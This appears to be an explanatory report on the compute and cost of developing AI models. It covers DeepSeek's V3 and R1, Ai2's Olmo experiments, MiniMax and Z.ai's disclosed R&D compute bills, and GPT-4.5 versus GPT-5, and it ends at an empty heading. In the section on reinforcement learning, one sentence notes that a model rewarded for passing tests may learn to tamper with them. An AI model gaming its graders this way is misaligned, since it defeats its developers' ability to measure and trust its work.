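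The figure is plausible for what it covers. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) applies general scaling formulas to V3's size and estimates about 2.5 million chip-hours, within about 10% of DeepSeek's number. But the total leaves out some of the compute behind even the final model. DeepSeek used an internal version of R1, its reasoning model, to generate training examples for V3's post-training. Training the version of R1 that it later released took about 147,000 chip-hours, some thirty times the table's figure for all of V3's post-training.

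After DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, many people overlooked this exclusion and treated $5.6 million as the full cost of developing V3. Some attached the figure to R1, for which DeepSeek had not yet published any cost. CTV News' *China's DeepSeek says its hit AI model cost just US$294,000 to train* reports that investors sold technology shares because they feared cheap models would threaten companies such as Nvidia. Nvidia's shares fell 17% in one day, according to weijinresearch's *DeepSeek-V4*.

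A fair comparison is between one final run and another. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) compares DeepSeek-V3's final run with that of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, a model of similar or lower quality. Llama took 30.84 million chip-hours, and DeepSeek-V3 took about an eleventh as many on chips that were no better. That is a large gain in efficiency, but it doesn't show how much compute either company used for experiments.

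DeepSeek disclosed R1's cost in September 2025 in a revised version of the R1 paper, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), published in Nature. DeepSeek used 512 H800s for about 198 hours to train R1-Zero, a first version made with reinforcement learning, and for about 80 hours to train R1. Generating data for fine-tuning took another 5,000 chip-hours. At $2 per chip-hour, the total is the $294,000 that newspapers reported. This excludes the trials on the smaller model, which DeepSeek ran on older A100 chips, and the cost of V3, on which R1 is built.

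Some coverage repeated the earlier mistake. ITPro's *DeepSeek's R1 model training costs pour cold water* compared the $294,000 with Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's projection that building a new model could cost upwards of $100 billion, and concluded that the projection had been "completely shot down". Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* was more careful and added V3's cost, but described the $6 million as what DeepSeek spent to make the base model. The Decoder's *Deepseek says training its R1 model cost just $294,000* reports outside estimates for the whole V3 project ranging from tens of millions of dollars to several hundred million.

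*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that V4-Pro, DeepSeek's flagship model, has 49 billion active parameters and was trained on 33 trillion tokens. These figures imply about 10^25 FLOP for pretraining, three times as much as for V3. DeepSeek has not disclosed what hardware it used, according to Gizchina's *DeepSeek V4 is here*, so outsiders can't convert the FLOP into chip-hours or money with much confidence.

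### Ai2's counts of development work

*Holistically Evaluating the Environmental Impact of Creating Language Models* (Morrison, Na and colleagues, 2025) gave the first public count of the resources used to develop language models. It covered Ai2 models with 20 million to 13 billion active parameters. Ai2 had made 813 development runs to stabilise training, compare initialisation methods, and choose hyperparameters and data mixtures. These runs used 459 megawatt-hours of electricity and the final training runs used 913, so development accounted for about a third of the total.

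Ai2's list of final runs includes six models that it trained for internal experiments and never released. Counting them as development raises the ratio of development to final training from 0.5 to about 0.65. Measuring in chip-hours also gives a higher ratio, 0.7, since development took 680,000 of the 1.65 million hours. The chips drew less power per hour during development, perhaps because they spent more time waiting.

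The ratio was far higher for Olmo 3, a series of models with 7 billion or 32 billion parameters, some of them reasoning models. Morrison, Smith and Strubell (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Thinking*, counted 6.85 million chip-hours for development and 1.49 million for final training, a ratio of 4.6 to 1.

| Stage of Olmo 3 | Development, chip-hours | Final runs, chip-hours | Development share |
|---|---|---|---|
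| Pretraining | 2,790,000 | 1,285,000 | 68% |
| Mid-training and data mixing | 2,419,000 | 62,000 | 97% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 278,000 | 21,000 | 93% |
| Preference optimisation | 65,000 | 2,000 | 97% |
| Reinforcement learning | 1,297,000 | 115,000 | 92% |
| Total | 6,850,000 | 1,485,000 | 82% |

Mid-training is a short stage of training on carefully chosen data after the main pretraining. Preference optimisation teaches the model to favour better answers over worse ones. Both have small final runs, but Ai2 tried many versions of each.

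Morrison and colleagues attribute the higher share to the number of stages, since each needs its own experiments. That can't be the whole explanation, because Ai2 also did far more experimenting per stage. In pretraining alone, development took more than twice as many chip-hours as the final runs, compared with 0.7 times for the entire earlier series. The increase is larger than the 2026 paper suggests, because it gives the earlier share as about 50% of total compute, while the 2025 paper found development to be about 50% *of training*.

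Ai2's final runs grew more slowly than its total compute, as seems to have happened on a larger scale at the frontier labs. By Ai2's counts, its total rose fivefold between the two series, from 1.65 million chip-hours to 8.34 million, while the hours spent on final runs rose only by half. The largest run grew about two and a half times in FLOP. Had final runs kept their earlier share of the total, they would have had more than three times as many chip-hours as they got. Their slow growth was therefore almost entirely a result of how Ai2 divided its compute.

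The 4.6 figure excludes the compute used to generate synthetic data. Ai2 used about 4.9 million hours on AMD chips for this, and reports those hours separately because an hour on these chips isn't comparable to an hour on an H100. Ai2 estimates that generating the data emitted 675 tonnes of carbon dioxide, slightly more than the 647 tonnes from all the final runs.

Ai2's technical report puts the cost of the largest Olmo 3 reasoning model at $2.75 million, based on running 1,024 H100s for 56 days at $2 per GPU-hour. At the same rate, everything in the table above would cost $16.7 million, about six times as much.

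Smaller research projects can also use much of their compute on exploratory work and failed jobs. The language-modelling experiments reported in *DeepLoop* (2026) used about 3,700 chip-hours, and exploratory experiments left out of the paper used another 7,000. The LinMix project used about 51,000 chip-hours, a third of them for preliminary work and failed jobs.

### An earlier allowance for experiments

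Before these counts existed, analysts had to guess how much compute development used. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) assumed in *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* that a model's total compute was between 1.2 and 4 times that of its final run, with a median of 2.2. At the median, development would use 1.2 FLOP for every FLOP in the final run.

They had four pieces of evidence. The smaller versions of GPT-3 took at least 14% as much compute as the main model. Smaller models took 63% of the total compute for BLOOM, an open model from 2022. The developers of Meta's OPT-175B put their total cost at about twice that of the largest run. An estimate for Meta's AI infrastructure put the ratio of experiments to training at one to two, but "training" there included some tuning and retraining.

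| Project | Measure | Total as a multiple of final runs |
|---|---|---|
| Allowance by Cottier and colleagues | FLOP | 1.2 to 4 |
| BLOOM | FLOP | 2.7 |
| OLMo models up to early 2025 | Energy | 1.5 |
| OLMo models up to early 2025 | Chip-hours | 1.7 |
| Olmo 3 | Chip-hours | 5.6 |
| OpenAI in 2024 | Money | about 10 |

The allowance fits Ai2's first count well but is too low for Olmo 3. It was based entirely on models trained before labs added long post-training with reinforcement learning. Applying the median to DeepSeek-V3 would raise its cost from $5.6 million to about $12 million, and applying Ai2's multiple for Olmo 3 would raise it to $31 million. DeepSeek's own ratio is unknown, so neither figure is an estimate of what it spent.

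Ai2's ratio doesn't apply directly to a frontier lab either, because an experiment has to be a certain size to be informative, and that size is a larger fraction of a small final run than of a large one. At 30% utilisation, all of Olmo 3's development would come to about 7 x 10^24 FLOP, so a frontier lab could repeat it with 7% of the compute of a 10^26 FLOP run. If the lab uses several times as much compute on other R&D as on its final runs, it must be doing much larger experiments, many more of them, or other kinds of work.

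There are good reasons to expect all three. A frontier lab has more researchers, several product lines and more money at risk in its flagship model. Its R&D spending also covers unreleased models, synthetic data and research that may not produce a model for years, whereas Ai2's 82% covers the development of a single series. Morrison and colleagues regard that 82% as consistent with Denain and Wu's estimate that 77% to 90% of R&D compute spending at three companies went to work other than final runs. The similarity is encouraging, but the two figures measure different things.

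### How much experimentation is worth paying for

Small tests can mislead, which is one argument for heavy spending before the final run. In DeepSeek's ablations, multi-token prediction raised the small model's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, from 50.0 to 53.3, but lowered the large model's from 67.5 to 66.6. The new load-balancing method also raised the small model's MMLU score and lowered the large one's. DeepSeek kept both techniques because they improved most other scores at the larger size, particularly in coding.

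Some ideas fail altogether. DeepSeek found that hyper-connections, which widen the paths carrying information between a model's layers, often made training unstable when it stacked many layers, so it had to constrain them mathematically before using them in V4. Other ideas look modest at first but become more valuable with scale. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) gives the example of the Transformer, the architecture behind nearly all current language models, whose advantage over older designs grows with training compute.

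Larger runs also cost more when they fail. If a flagship run costs $390 million, the midpoint estimate for GPT-4.5, a derisking run at 5% of its size costs about $20 million. The smaller run pays for itself if it lowers the chance of wasting the whole flagship run by more than five percentage points.

Labs apply a similar test to their experiments. Ted Moskovitz, who leads Anthropic's Science of Scaling team, described the process in an interview at a 2026 conference, summarised in Air Street Press' *Turning compute into intelligence*. Researchers ask whether an answer would be worth the resources or would be interesting but "ultimately less useful to making Claude smarter". Results that pass go to the people who decide on the big training runs, and help reduce uncertainty before Anthropic commits the compute. Moskovitz also warned that controlled experiments are hard to run on such complex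 systems, and that researchers have to know what they cannot conclude from a result. He gave no figures for how many experiments pass.

One argument that labs waste some of this compute is that they duplicate each other's work. Frontier labs keep many of their results secret, so several presumably spend compute discovering the same things, including which ideas fail. Epoch AI notes that knowledge leaks through publications, gossip and researchers who change jobs, but a lab still has to work out how to make a borrowed idea succeed in its own models.

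Better experimental design could also save some compute. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) placed many pretraining experiments inside a single training run of a model with about a billion parameters. The run took 15 days on eight H100s. Training remained stable, and the experiments didn't seem to disturb it. The method suits questions about data, because different experiments can alter different parts of the training text. It can't compare architectures, because all the experiments share one model.

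In reinforcement learning for Olmo 3, one group of Ai2's chips generated attempts at tasks while another updated the model, and the second group spent about 75% of its time waiting for the first. If that was also true during development, the waiting used up about 380,000 chip-hours, less than 5% of the project's total. Even if a third of Olmo 3's development had been avoidable, the rest would still have taken three times as many chip-hours as the final runs.

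## MiniMax and Z.ai: two companies that published their R&D compute bills

In January 2026 two Chinese AI companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, listed their shares in Hong Kong. The listings required them to publish prospectuses with several years of accounts, including what they paid for R&D compute. The equivalent figure for OpenAI came from leaked documents and was partly a forecast.

MiniMax, based in Shanghai, makes language models, the video generator Hailuo and the companion app Talkie. Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, makes the GLM language models and earns most of its revenue by installing them on customers' own hardware. Denain and Wu put R&D compute spending at $141 million for MiniMax and $216 million for Z.ai, compared with OpenAI's $5 billion in 2024. They then estimated how much of each bill paid for the final training runs of released models.

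### What the bills cover

MiniMax records the cost of "model training, fine-tuning and experimentation" as R&D, and the cost of running models for users as a cost of sales. It rents all its R&D compute from cloud companies, so a single line in its accounts covers all of that compute. The line doesn't separate final training runs from architecture experiments, prototypes and large-scale evaluations, so the share spent on final runs is still an outside estimate.

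Z.ai's bill is less complete. It covers only fees for third-party computing services, and the company also owns and leases some equipment.

Both companies spent far more on compute for R&D than on compute for serving users. Epoch AI lists $142 million for R&D compute and $38 million for inference at MiniMax in the first nine months of 2025. It lists $183 million for R&D compute and $9 million for inference at Z.ai in the first half of that year. Z.ai's inference bill is small partly because customers who install its models supply their own chips.

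### How Denain and Wu calculated the shares

Denain and Wu kept the one-quarter lag between spending and model releases from Epoch AI's estimate for OpenAI. For MiniMax, they used spending from October 2024 to September 2025 and models released in 2025. For Z.ai, they used spending from July 2024 to June 2025 and models released from October 2024 to September 2025. When a company released both a base model and a fine-tuned version, they counted the base model's training only once.

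They converted each model's FLOP into dollars with the usual cost formula. They assumed H800 chips with a peak of 989 trillion operations a second, utilisation of 15% to 35% for pretraining and supervised fine-tuning, and a price of $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. At the geometric midpoints of those ranges, 10^24 FLOP costs about $2.6 million.

One language model, MiniMax-M2, was trained in 8-bit arithmetic. Denain and Wu assumed that the chip used to train it has a peak speed of 1,513 trillion operations a second. An H100 reaches 1,979 trillion, and they say elsewhere that the two chips have the same peak speed. Using the higher figure would lower M2's estimated cost by about a quarter.

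Denain and Wu measured the uncertainty with a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeats a calculation many times with randomly drawn inputs. Each of the 50,000 draws picked a utilisation, a price and, for models with too little published information, a FLOP count. Within a draw, every model got the same utilisation and price, because Denain and Wu think these depend mainly on the market and the period. If the assumed price is too low, it is therefore too low for every model, and the errors don't cancel out. Utilisation and price alone can make a final-run share about twice as high or half as high as the central estimate.

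The article gives two utilisation ranges for reinforcement learning, 5% to 20% in the main text and 1% to 10% in the appendix, and it is unclear which one produced the published results. Reinforcement learning is about three times as expensive at the midpoint of the appendix's range as at the midpoint of the main text's. If it made up a tenth of MiniMax's final-run costs under the main text's range, switching to the appendix's would raise a final-run share of 22.6% to about 27%.

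The published shares are 22.6% for MiniMax and 12.3% for Z.ai, compared with 9.6% for OpenAI.

### One video model

MiniMax's result depends heavily on Hailuo 02, a video generator. Denain and Wu had to guess its training cost, and their 90% interval runs from $5 million to $51 million. The median, $18 million, is about 40% of what they think MiniMax spent on all its final runs. They consider that share reasonable because Hailuo brought in 32.7% of MiniMax's revenue in 2025, and companies tend to spend more on training commercially important models. This is a loose check that could hardly distinguish a cost of $10 million from one of $30 million.

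Excluding the Hailuo family's final runs lowers MiniMax's final-run share to 12.2% (90% interval: 6.4% to 23.5%), which would be level with Z.ai and close to OpenAI. This understates the share for MiniMax's other models, because the R&D bill still includes Hailuo's experiments. If a third of the R&D bill went to Hailuo, the share for the other models would be about 18%. If Hailuo accounted for the same fraction of the R&D bill as of the final runs, their share would be 22.6%, the same as with Hailuo included.

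### Which twelve months the bills cover

The amounts that Denain and Wu quote don't seem to match the periods they describe. MiniMax gives these figures for cloud services used in training:

| Period | Cloud services for training | All R&D expenses |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $4.1 million | $10.6 million |
| 2023 | $47.2 million | $70.0 million |
| 2024 | $140.6 million | $189.0 million |
| January to September 2024 | $103.1 million | $138.7 million |
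| January to September 2025 | $142.4 million | $180.3 million |

The quoted $141 million is the bill for calendar 2024. Subtracting the first nine months of that year leaves $37.5 million for the last quarter. Adding the first nine months of 2025 to that quarter gives $180 million for October 2024 through September 2025.

Denain and Wu probably divided by $180 million and quoted the wrong amount in the text. Removing Hailuo lowers the share by 10.4 percentage points, which is $18.7 million out of $180 million but only $14.7 million out of $141 million. The first number is much closer to the $18 million they give for Hailuo 02, though this is only a hint because medians don't subtract exactly. If they did divide by $180 million, the final runs for all of MiniMax's 2025 models cost about $41 million in total. At the midpoint assumptions, that buys around 1.6 x 10^25 FLOP, about a sixth of the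 compute of a single 10^26 FLOP run. If they divided by $141 million instead, the correct share is about 17.7%.

Z.ai's $216 million has a similar problem. Epoch AI's breakdown puts the company's R&D compute spending at $183 million in the first half of 2025, which would leave only $33 million for the second half of 2024. Compute would have jumped from less than a fifth of R&D expenses to more than four-fifths. A change in how Z.ai acquired its compute could explain part of that jump. Knowledge Atlas Technology's *Annual Results Announcement for the Year Ended 31 December 2025*, published under Z.ai's legal name, says that the company mainly leased equipment in 2024, which counted as capital expenditure, and mainly bought computing services in 2025. The $216 million may also be the figure for calendar 2024, like MiniMax's $141 million, in which case spending from July 2024 through June 2025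 was probably above $300 million.

| Change to the estimate | Final-run share |
|---|---|
| MiniMax, as published | 22.6% |
| Published share used the 2024 bill, now corrected | 17.7% |
| Hailuo 02 cost $5 million | 15% |
| Hailuo 02 cost $51 million | 41% |
| No Hailuo final runs, same R&D bill | 12.2% |
| Z.ai, as published | 12.3% |
| All of Z.ai's 2024 capital expenditure added to the bill | 9.5% |
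| Z.ai's bill was $314 million | 8.5% |

The rows for Hailuo 02's cost assume a MiniMax bill of $180 million, and the last two rows assume that Denain and Wu divided by $216 million. Final runs account for less than half of R&D compute spending in every row. MiniMax's lead over Z.ai is less certain, since it depends mostly on the guess about Hailuo.

### Whether followers can skip experiments

Denain and Wu use the shares to test a common claim that companies behind the frontier should need fewer experiments than the leaders, and so be able to put a larger share of their R&D compute into final runs. A leading lab has many plausible research directions and has to run experiments to find the good ones. A follower can learn which ones work from papers, rumours and the behaviour of the leader's models, and sometimes it only needs to know that something is possible.

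This could happen through distillation, in which the follower sends a stronger model many prompts and trains its own model to imitate the answers. Another company pays for the chips that generate the answers, so the follower's R&D compute bill doesn't include that cost. The answers also reflect the leader's experiments with training tasks and rewards, some of which the follower no longer has to repeat.

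Suppose a lab spends $20 million on final runs, $20 million on generating data and $60 million on experiments, so final runs are 20% of the total. If distillation replaces the data generation and a third of the experiments, the total falls to $60 million and the final runs' share rises to 33%, even though they cost the same. The share rises less if distillation also replaces some of the reinforcement learning in the final runs. If that cut their cost to $12 million, their share would be 23%.

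MiniMax fits the prediction. Denain and Wu cite Anthropic's disclosure that MiniMax extracted more than 13 million exchanges from Claude, more than two other Chinese labs, DeepSeek and Moonshot. Training on those exchanges would have barely changed the cost of the final runs. At an assumed 2,000 tokens each, they come to 26 billion tokens, less than a thousandth of what DeepSeek used to train V4-Pro. Any large effect on MiniMax's share would therefore have to come from work the company avoided.

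Z.ai doesn't fit, because its share is close to OpenAI's. There is also less evidence that it distilled. The testing company Andon Labs found that GLM-5 often identifies itself as Claude, but Denain and Wu note that a model could pick this up from AI-generated text on the web. GLM-5 is also newer than the Z.ai models in their sample.

MiniMax still runs experiments. Raschka's *MiniMax M2 Technical Report Notes* describes tests of how finely to divide a mixture-of-experts model at a fixed compute budget. The benefit was much smaller on some benchmarks than on others. MiniMax also built its own training tasks for coding agents. It started with finished changes to software projects on GitHub, had an agent set up a working copy of each project, and selected tests that should fail before the change and pass after it. It then made more tasks from the same projects, for example by inserting bugs.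 Outsiders can copy the idea from the report, but they need compute to build and check the tasks.

Epoch AI draws a similar conclusion in its article on whether smaller labs can keep up. It argues that borrowed ideas probably can't make up for a tenfold difference in compute, and that even a follower that instantly understood a new model would need perhaps three months to train its own. It cites MiniMax and Z.ai as companies that still spend much more on experiments than on final training runs. As with OpenAI, though, the spending outside final runs covers more than experiments.

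Three companies are too few to settle whether followers save on experiments, and they differ in more than their distance from the frontier. Experiments take up a larger share of a small budget, as at Ai2, which would lower a follower's final-run share even if it copied many ideas. A lab that releases nearly everything it trains will have a higher final-run share than one that keeps models internal, whichever is ahead. And if each estimate could be off by a factor of two, the gap between MiniMax's 22.6% and OpenAI's 9.6% could be mostly error. Followers may well save on experiments, but not enough to make final runs the main expense at either Chinese company.

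### Accounts published since the listings

Both companies have since reported results for all of 2025 and the first half of 2026. MiniMax's R&D expenses rose 33.8% in 2025, to $253 million, according to CnTechPost's *MiniMax reports 159% revenue surge in 1st post-IPO earnings* (2026). They more than doubled in the first half of 2026, to $296.9 million from $124.3 million a year earlier, according to MiniMax's *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026), which attributes the rise mainly to cloud services for training.

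The total includes pay for R&D staff. MiniMax paid its employees $68.9 million in the half-year, and a little over 70% of all pay had gone to R&D staff in the first nine months of 2025. If that proportion held, R&D compute cost about $240 million, more than in the whole twelve months that Denain and Wu studied. Spending on serving users grew even faster. Cost of sales, which had been over 90% inference in earlier years, rose from $26.7 million to $95.8 million. Serving therefore probably rose from about a fifth of MiniMax's compute spending in 2025 to a little over a quarter.

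Z.ai's R&D expenses were 3.18 billion yuan ($442 million) in 2025, up 45%. They were 2.13 billion yuan in the first half of 2026, up 34% on a year earlier, according to the company's *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026). The 2025 increase doesn't reliably show how much its compute grew, because the company attributes it partly to staff costs, and the value of shares granted to employees across the company rose from 24 million to 558 million yuan. Capital expenditure also fell by 388 million yuan as Z.ai switched from leasing equipment to buying services, so some of the increase in computing fees replaced spending previously recorded elsewhere in the accounts.

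These figures don't show whether the final-run shares changed, because neither company reports the cost of its final runs separately. To keep final runs at 22.6% of its R&D compute spending for the six months, MiniMax would have had to spend about $54 million on them, compared with roughly $41 million for all its 2025 models. It released a new flagship language model, M3, in that half-year and a video model, H3, shortly afterwards. Both companies are now preparing to list in mainland China as well, according to China Daily's *MiniMax prepares for A-share launch* (2026), so more detailed accounts may follow.

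## GPT-4.5 and GPT-5: a newer model trained with less compute

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025 and GPT-5 that August. GPT-5 was better at most tasks, yet it probably took less compute to train, even though OpenAI's computing fleet more than quadrupled that year.

OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 with an unusually large pretraining run. By the time it released the model, it had found another way to improve its models. For the o-series, it took base models (models that have finished pretraining) that were probably no larger than GPT-4o's and trained them with reinforcement learning to reason at length. It then did the same on a larger scale for GPT-5. The scores below come from Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, which uses an index that combines many benchmarks.

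| Model | Release | Score | Main source of improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 128 | |
| o1-mini | September 2024 | 136 | RL on a small model |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142 | RL |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 137 | Larger pretraining run |
| o3 | April 2025 | 147 | More RL |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 | More RL |

GPT-4.5 was already behind o1 on the day OpenAI released it, and about level with o1-mini, a small model five months older.

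### Evidence that GPT-5 was the smaller run

In September 2025, Epoch AI judged that GPT-4.5's final training run "very likely" used more compute than GPT-5's. OpenAI has not disclosed either figure. Epoch AI thinks developing GPT-5, including experiments, probably took more compute in total than developing GPT-4.5.

The chip count and dates used to estimate GPT-4.5's cost imply that its training took about 2 x 10^26 FLOP at 30% utilisation, though this figure could easily be wrong by a factor of two. It is about nine times the midpoint estimate for GPT-4o. If GPT-5's base model took as much pretraining compute as GPT-4o's, OpenAI would have had to use nearly eight times that amount on reinforcement learning for GPT-5's total training compute to match GPT-4.5's.

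Better evidence about the base models came in November 2026, when Pachocki (2026) published the pretraining loss of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5 in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wants developers to use the measure in shared safety standards, and decided that this goal mattered more than the help that publishing the losses would give competitors.

*Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains how to calculate a model's loss on text it has not seen. The tester takes the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next, then averages the results over the text. This average is also called log-perplexity. A model that always gave the right token a probability of 50% would have a loss of 0.69, and one that always gave it 80% would have a loss of 0.22. OpenAI measured this loss for 13 models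 on a fixed set of files from its own codebase, according to *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), published by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models.

*OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) points out that loss barely changed between GPT-4, released in March 2023, and GPT-5.2, released in December 2025. GPT-5 was among the models whose loss stayed close to GPT-4's. GPT-4.5 had a much lower loss than the models released around it, and OpenAI did not match it until GPT-5.5 in 2026.

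This supports Epoch AI's estimate. Training recipes tend to improve, so a later model with a higher loss probably had less pretraining compute. But a higher loss can have other causes. Labs often train a small model for longer than is efficient because it will be cheap to serve, and such a model has a higher loss than a larger one trained with the same compute. The test also uses only code, so a model trained on less code would do worse on it.

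There are doubts about the measurements too. OpenAI may not have corrected for the new tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, that it introduced with GPT-4o. If a file goes from 100 tokens to 95 longer ones and the model predicts it equally well, a loss of 0.50 per token rises to 0.53. That increase is larger than the chart's average yearly improvement before 2026. An uncorrected change could have hidden some progress between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, but it would not explain why GPT-5.2 did worse than GPT-4.5 unless those two models also used different tokenizers. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the whole curve's shape is an artefact, and OpenAI acknowledges that the test set is small.

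Loss also leaves out everything that happens after pretraining. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, gives the example of GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. The curve therefore can't be used to estimate how much compute OpenAI used for GPT-5's reinforcement learning.

### How reinforcement learning uses chips

RL post-training repeats a short cycle many thousands of times. In a common version, the training program takes a batch of tasks, such as mathematics problems with known answers, and has the model attempt each one 16 times. A grader then scores each attempt, for example 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. If four of the 16 attempts at a problem are right, the average score is 0.25. The program subtracts this average from each score, which leaves +0.75 for the right attempts and −0.25 for the wrong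 ones. It then adjusts the model's parameters to make the tokens in the right attempts more likely and those in the wrong ones less likely. The adjusted model attempts the next batch.

Most of the chip time goes into running the attempts. In pretraining, a chip can process thousands of tokens at once because the text already exists, but during an attempt the model has to generate tokens one at a time, and the chips have to read its parameters from memory for each one. Some attempts also run far longer than others, and a coding task may have to wait for a test suite to finish.

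Generating a token takes about two operations per active parameter, and training on it takes about six. If utilisation is 5% during generation and 30% during training, chip time is proportional to 2 / 0.05 = 40 for generation and 6 / 0.30 = 20 for training. Generation then accounts for a quarter of the operations but two-thirds of the chip-hours, and overall utilisation is 13%.

The model also learns nothing from some attempts. If all 16 are right, or all 16 are wrong, every score equals the average, so there is nothing to adjust. If the program discards half the attempts for this reason, writing takes 80% of the chip-hours and utilisation falls to 10%. Both results are within the 5% to 20% range that Denain and Wu assumed in the main text of their study of final-run shares.

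The tasks therefore have to be hard enough that the model fails sometimes, but not always. As the model improves, the lab needs harder tasks. It also needs graders that the model can't exploit, because a model rewarded for passing tests may learn to tamper with them. The lab has to find out by experiment which tasks and settings work. Ai2 used about eleven chip-hours on RL trials for every chip-hour in Olmo 3's final RL runs. These trials take more compute on a larger model, since tripling the active parameters triples the operations for every token of every attempt.

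### Why an extra dollar went further in reinforcement learning

Epoch AI says that until about September 2024, most language models used about 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training. New reasoning methods then made tripling post-training compute at least as useful as tripling pretraining compute. For a model with $200 million of pretraining and $2 million of post-training, tripling pretraining would cost another $400 million, while tripling post-training would cost another $4 million.

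The same argument can be written as a formula:

*capability = a × ln(pretraining) + b × ln(RL)*

Here a and b measure how much the model gains from pretraining and RL, respectively. An extra dollar of pretraining adds a / pretraining to capability, and an extra dollar of RL adds b / RL. If a and b are equal and RL has a hundredth of pretraining's budget, an extra dollar adds 100 times as much capability when spent on RL. Once the budgets are equal, a dollar adds the same amount to either, and a lab should then increase both together. The formula is a simplification because it assumes that every tripling of spending produces the same gain.

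Epoch AI also estimates that the reasoning methods let a lab reach the same performance with a tenth of the pretraining. In its example, spending $20 million on pretraining and $2 million on post-training with the newer methods matches the performance that older methods reached with $200 million and $2 million. The post-training budget is the same in both cases, so the saving comes from a better method, not from more RL. Epoch AI calls the factor of ten a rough estimate from limited data, and it varies by benchmark.

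RL compute could grow in large jumps because it started so small. In the table, pretraining uses 100 units each of operations and chip-hours, and RL runs at a third of pretraining's utilisation.

| RL operations, relative to pretraining | Whole run, operations | Whole run, chip-hours |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 101 | 103 |
| 10% | 110 | 130 |
| 100% | 200 | 400 |
| 1,000% | 1,100 | 3,100 |

The first tenfold increase in RL compute adds 9% to the operations in the run, and the second adds 82%. The third makes the run five and a half times as large. Chip-hours start to rise steeply sooner, and the third increase multiplies them by almost eight. OpenAI's spending on compute grows about threefold a year, so the company would need nearly two years of growth to pay for the third increase without raising the run's share of the budget. Epoch AI cites an estimate that labs could scale up RL tenfold every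 four months, and in September 2025 it expected that they couldn't continue doing so for much more than another year.

At that pace, if RL used 1% as much compute as pretraining when OpenAI released o1 in December 2024, two tenfold steps would bring it to 100% by August 2025. With a base model like GPT-4o's, GPT-5 would then have taken about 4.5 x 10^25 FLOP, less than a quarter of GPT-4.5's total. If RL was already at 1% in September 2024, when OpenAI previewed o1, it would have reached almost six times pretraining by GPT-5's release. The total would then be 1.5 x 10^26 FLOP, too close to GPT-4.5's 2 x 10^26 to tell which run was larger. GPT-5's run was probably smaller, but Epoch AI's claim that this is "very likely" depends on OpenAI's RL compute having grown more slowly than the fastest plausible rate.

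Epoch AI argues that OpenAI lacked the time to apply RL to GPT-4.5, which would have combined the good returns from RL with the benefits of a larger model. The RL methods were new, each increase in scale needed more trials and more tasks, and both took longer on a larger model. Meanwhile, Anthropic's models were beating OpenAI's at coding, and many people had expected a model called GPT-5 since November 2023. OpenAI therefore scaled RL as far as it could on a smaller model.

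Other labs seem to have made a similar choice. Epoch AI found that in the two and a half years after GPT-4, most leading models were trained with less than three times as much compute as GPT-4. Had training compute grown fivefold a year, it would have increased more than fiftyfold. Some training runs, such as the one for Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, were larger but didn't produce clearly better models.

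Models improved faster after April 2024, with the best score on Epoch AI's index rising almost twice as fast as in the previous two years. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread begun in 2024, nostalgebraist points out that this acceleration came almost entirely from OpenAI, while Anthropic's progress sped up by a similar amount only in late 2025. If reasoning RL caused both accelerations, each lab got a large improvement when it adopted the method, without needing a much larger training run.

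### Other reasons for a smaller run

OpenAI may have been disappointed with GPT-4.5. The model scored nine points higher than GPT-4o with about nine times the compute, and two months later GPT-4.1, a much cheaper model, matched it. But pretraining still worked at this scale, since GPT-4.5's loss was clearly lower than that of other models of the time. The returns from pretraining were poor mainly compared with those from RL, as the allocation argument predicts.

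Łukasz Kaiser, a researcher at OpenAI, described the decision in similar terms in a November 2025 interview, according to a summary reposted in *The Open Road* (2025). He said larger pretraining runs still improved the models, but OpenAI turned to smaller models with the same capability for economic reasons. Around the time of GPT-4, all of OpenAI's compute had gone to training, but after ChatGPT became popular, it had to use chips to serve users.

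The expense of serving a large model was therefore probably part of the reason OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less compute. Epoch AI is unsure how much it mattered, because OpenAI could have trained a large model and distilled it into a smaller one. That would have solved the serving problem but not the shortage of time, since OpenAI would have had to finish the large model first.

A shortage of chips is a weaker explanation, because it accounts for OpenAI not training a full new generation but not for GPT-5 using less training compute than GPT-4.5. OpenAI had increased training compute about a hundredfold with each whole-numbered GPT. By that pattern, GPT-5 should have taken about ten times as much as GPT-4.5, or 2 x 10^27 FLOP. That was out of reach in early 2025, when OpenAI's entire fleet could do only about 9 x 10^26 FLOP in 90 days at 30% utilisation. But a run the size of GPT-4.5's would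 have needed just 22% of the fleet for 90 days, and about half that share by the middle of the year.

It is also possible that OpenAI tried to make a larger model and failed. In *gw's Shortform*, a comment on LessWrong, gw (2026) calls it common knowledge that OpenAI had been unable to scale up pretraining for two years before 2026. The Wall Street Journal's report of several Orion runs fits this account. We can't tell from OpenAI's spending whether it preferred RL or couldn't get a bigger pretraining run to work. Both may be true, since trouble with pretraining would have made RL more attractive, and good results from RL would have made fixing pretraining less urgent.

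GPT-5's final training run was a small part of what OpenAI spent on development. Even if it had cost as much as the $390 million estimated for GPT-4.5, it would have been about 4% of OpenAI's projected R&D compute spending for 2025.

### Whether GPT-6 reversed the pattern

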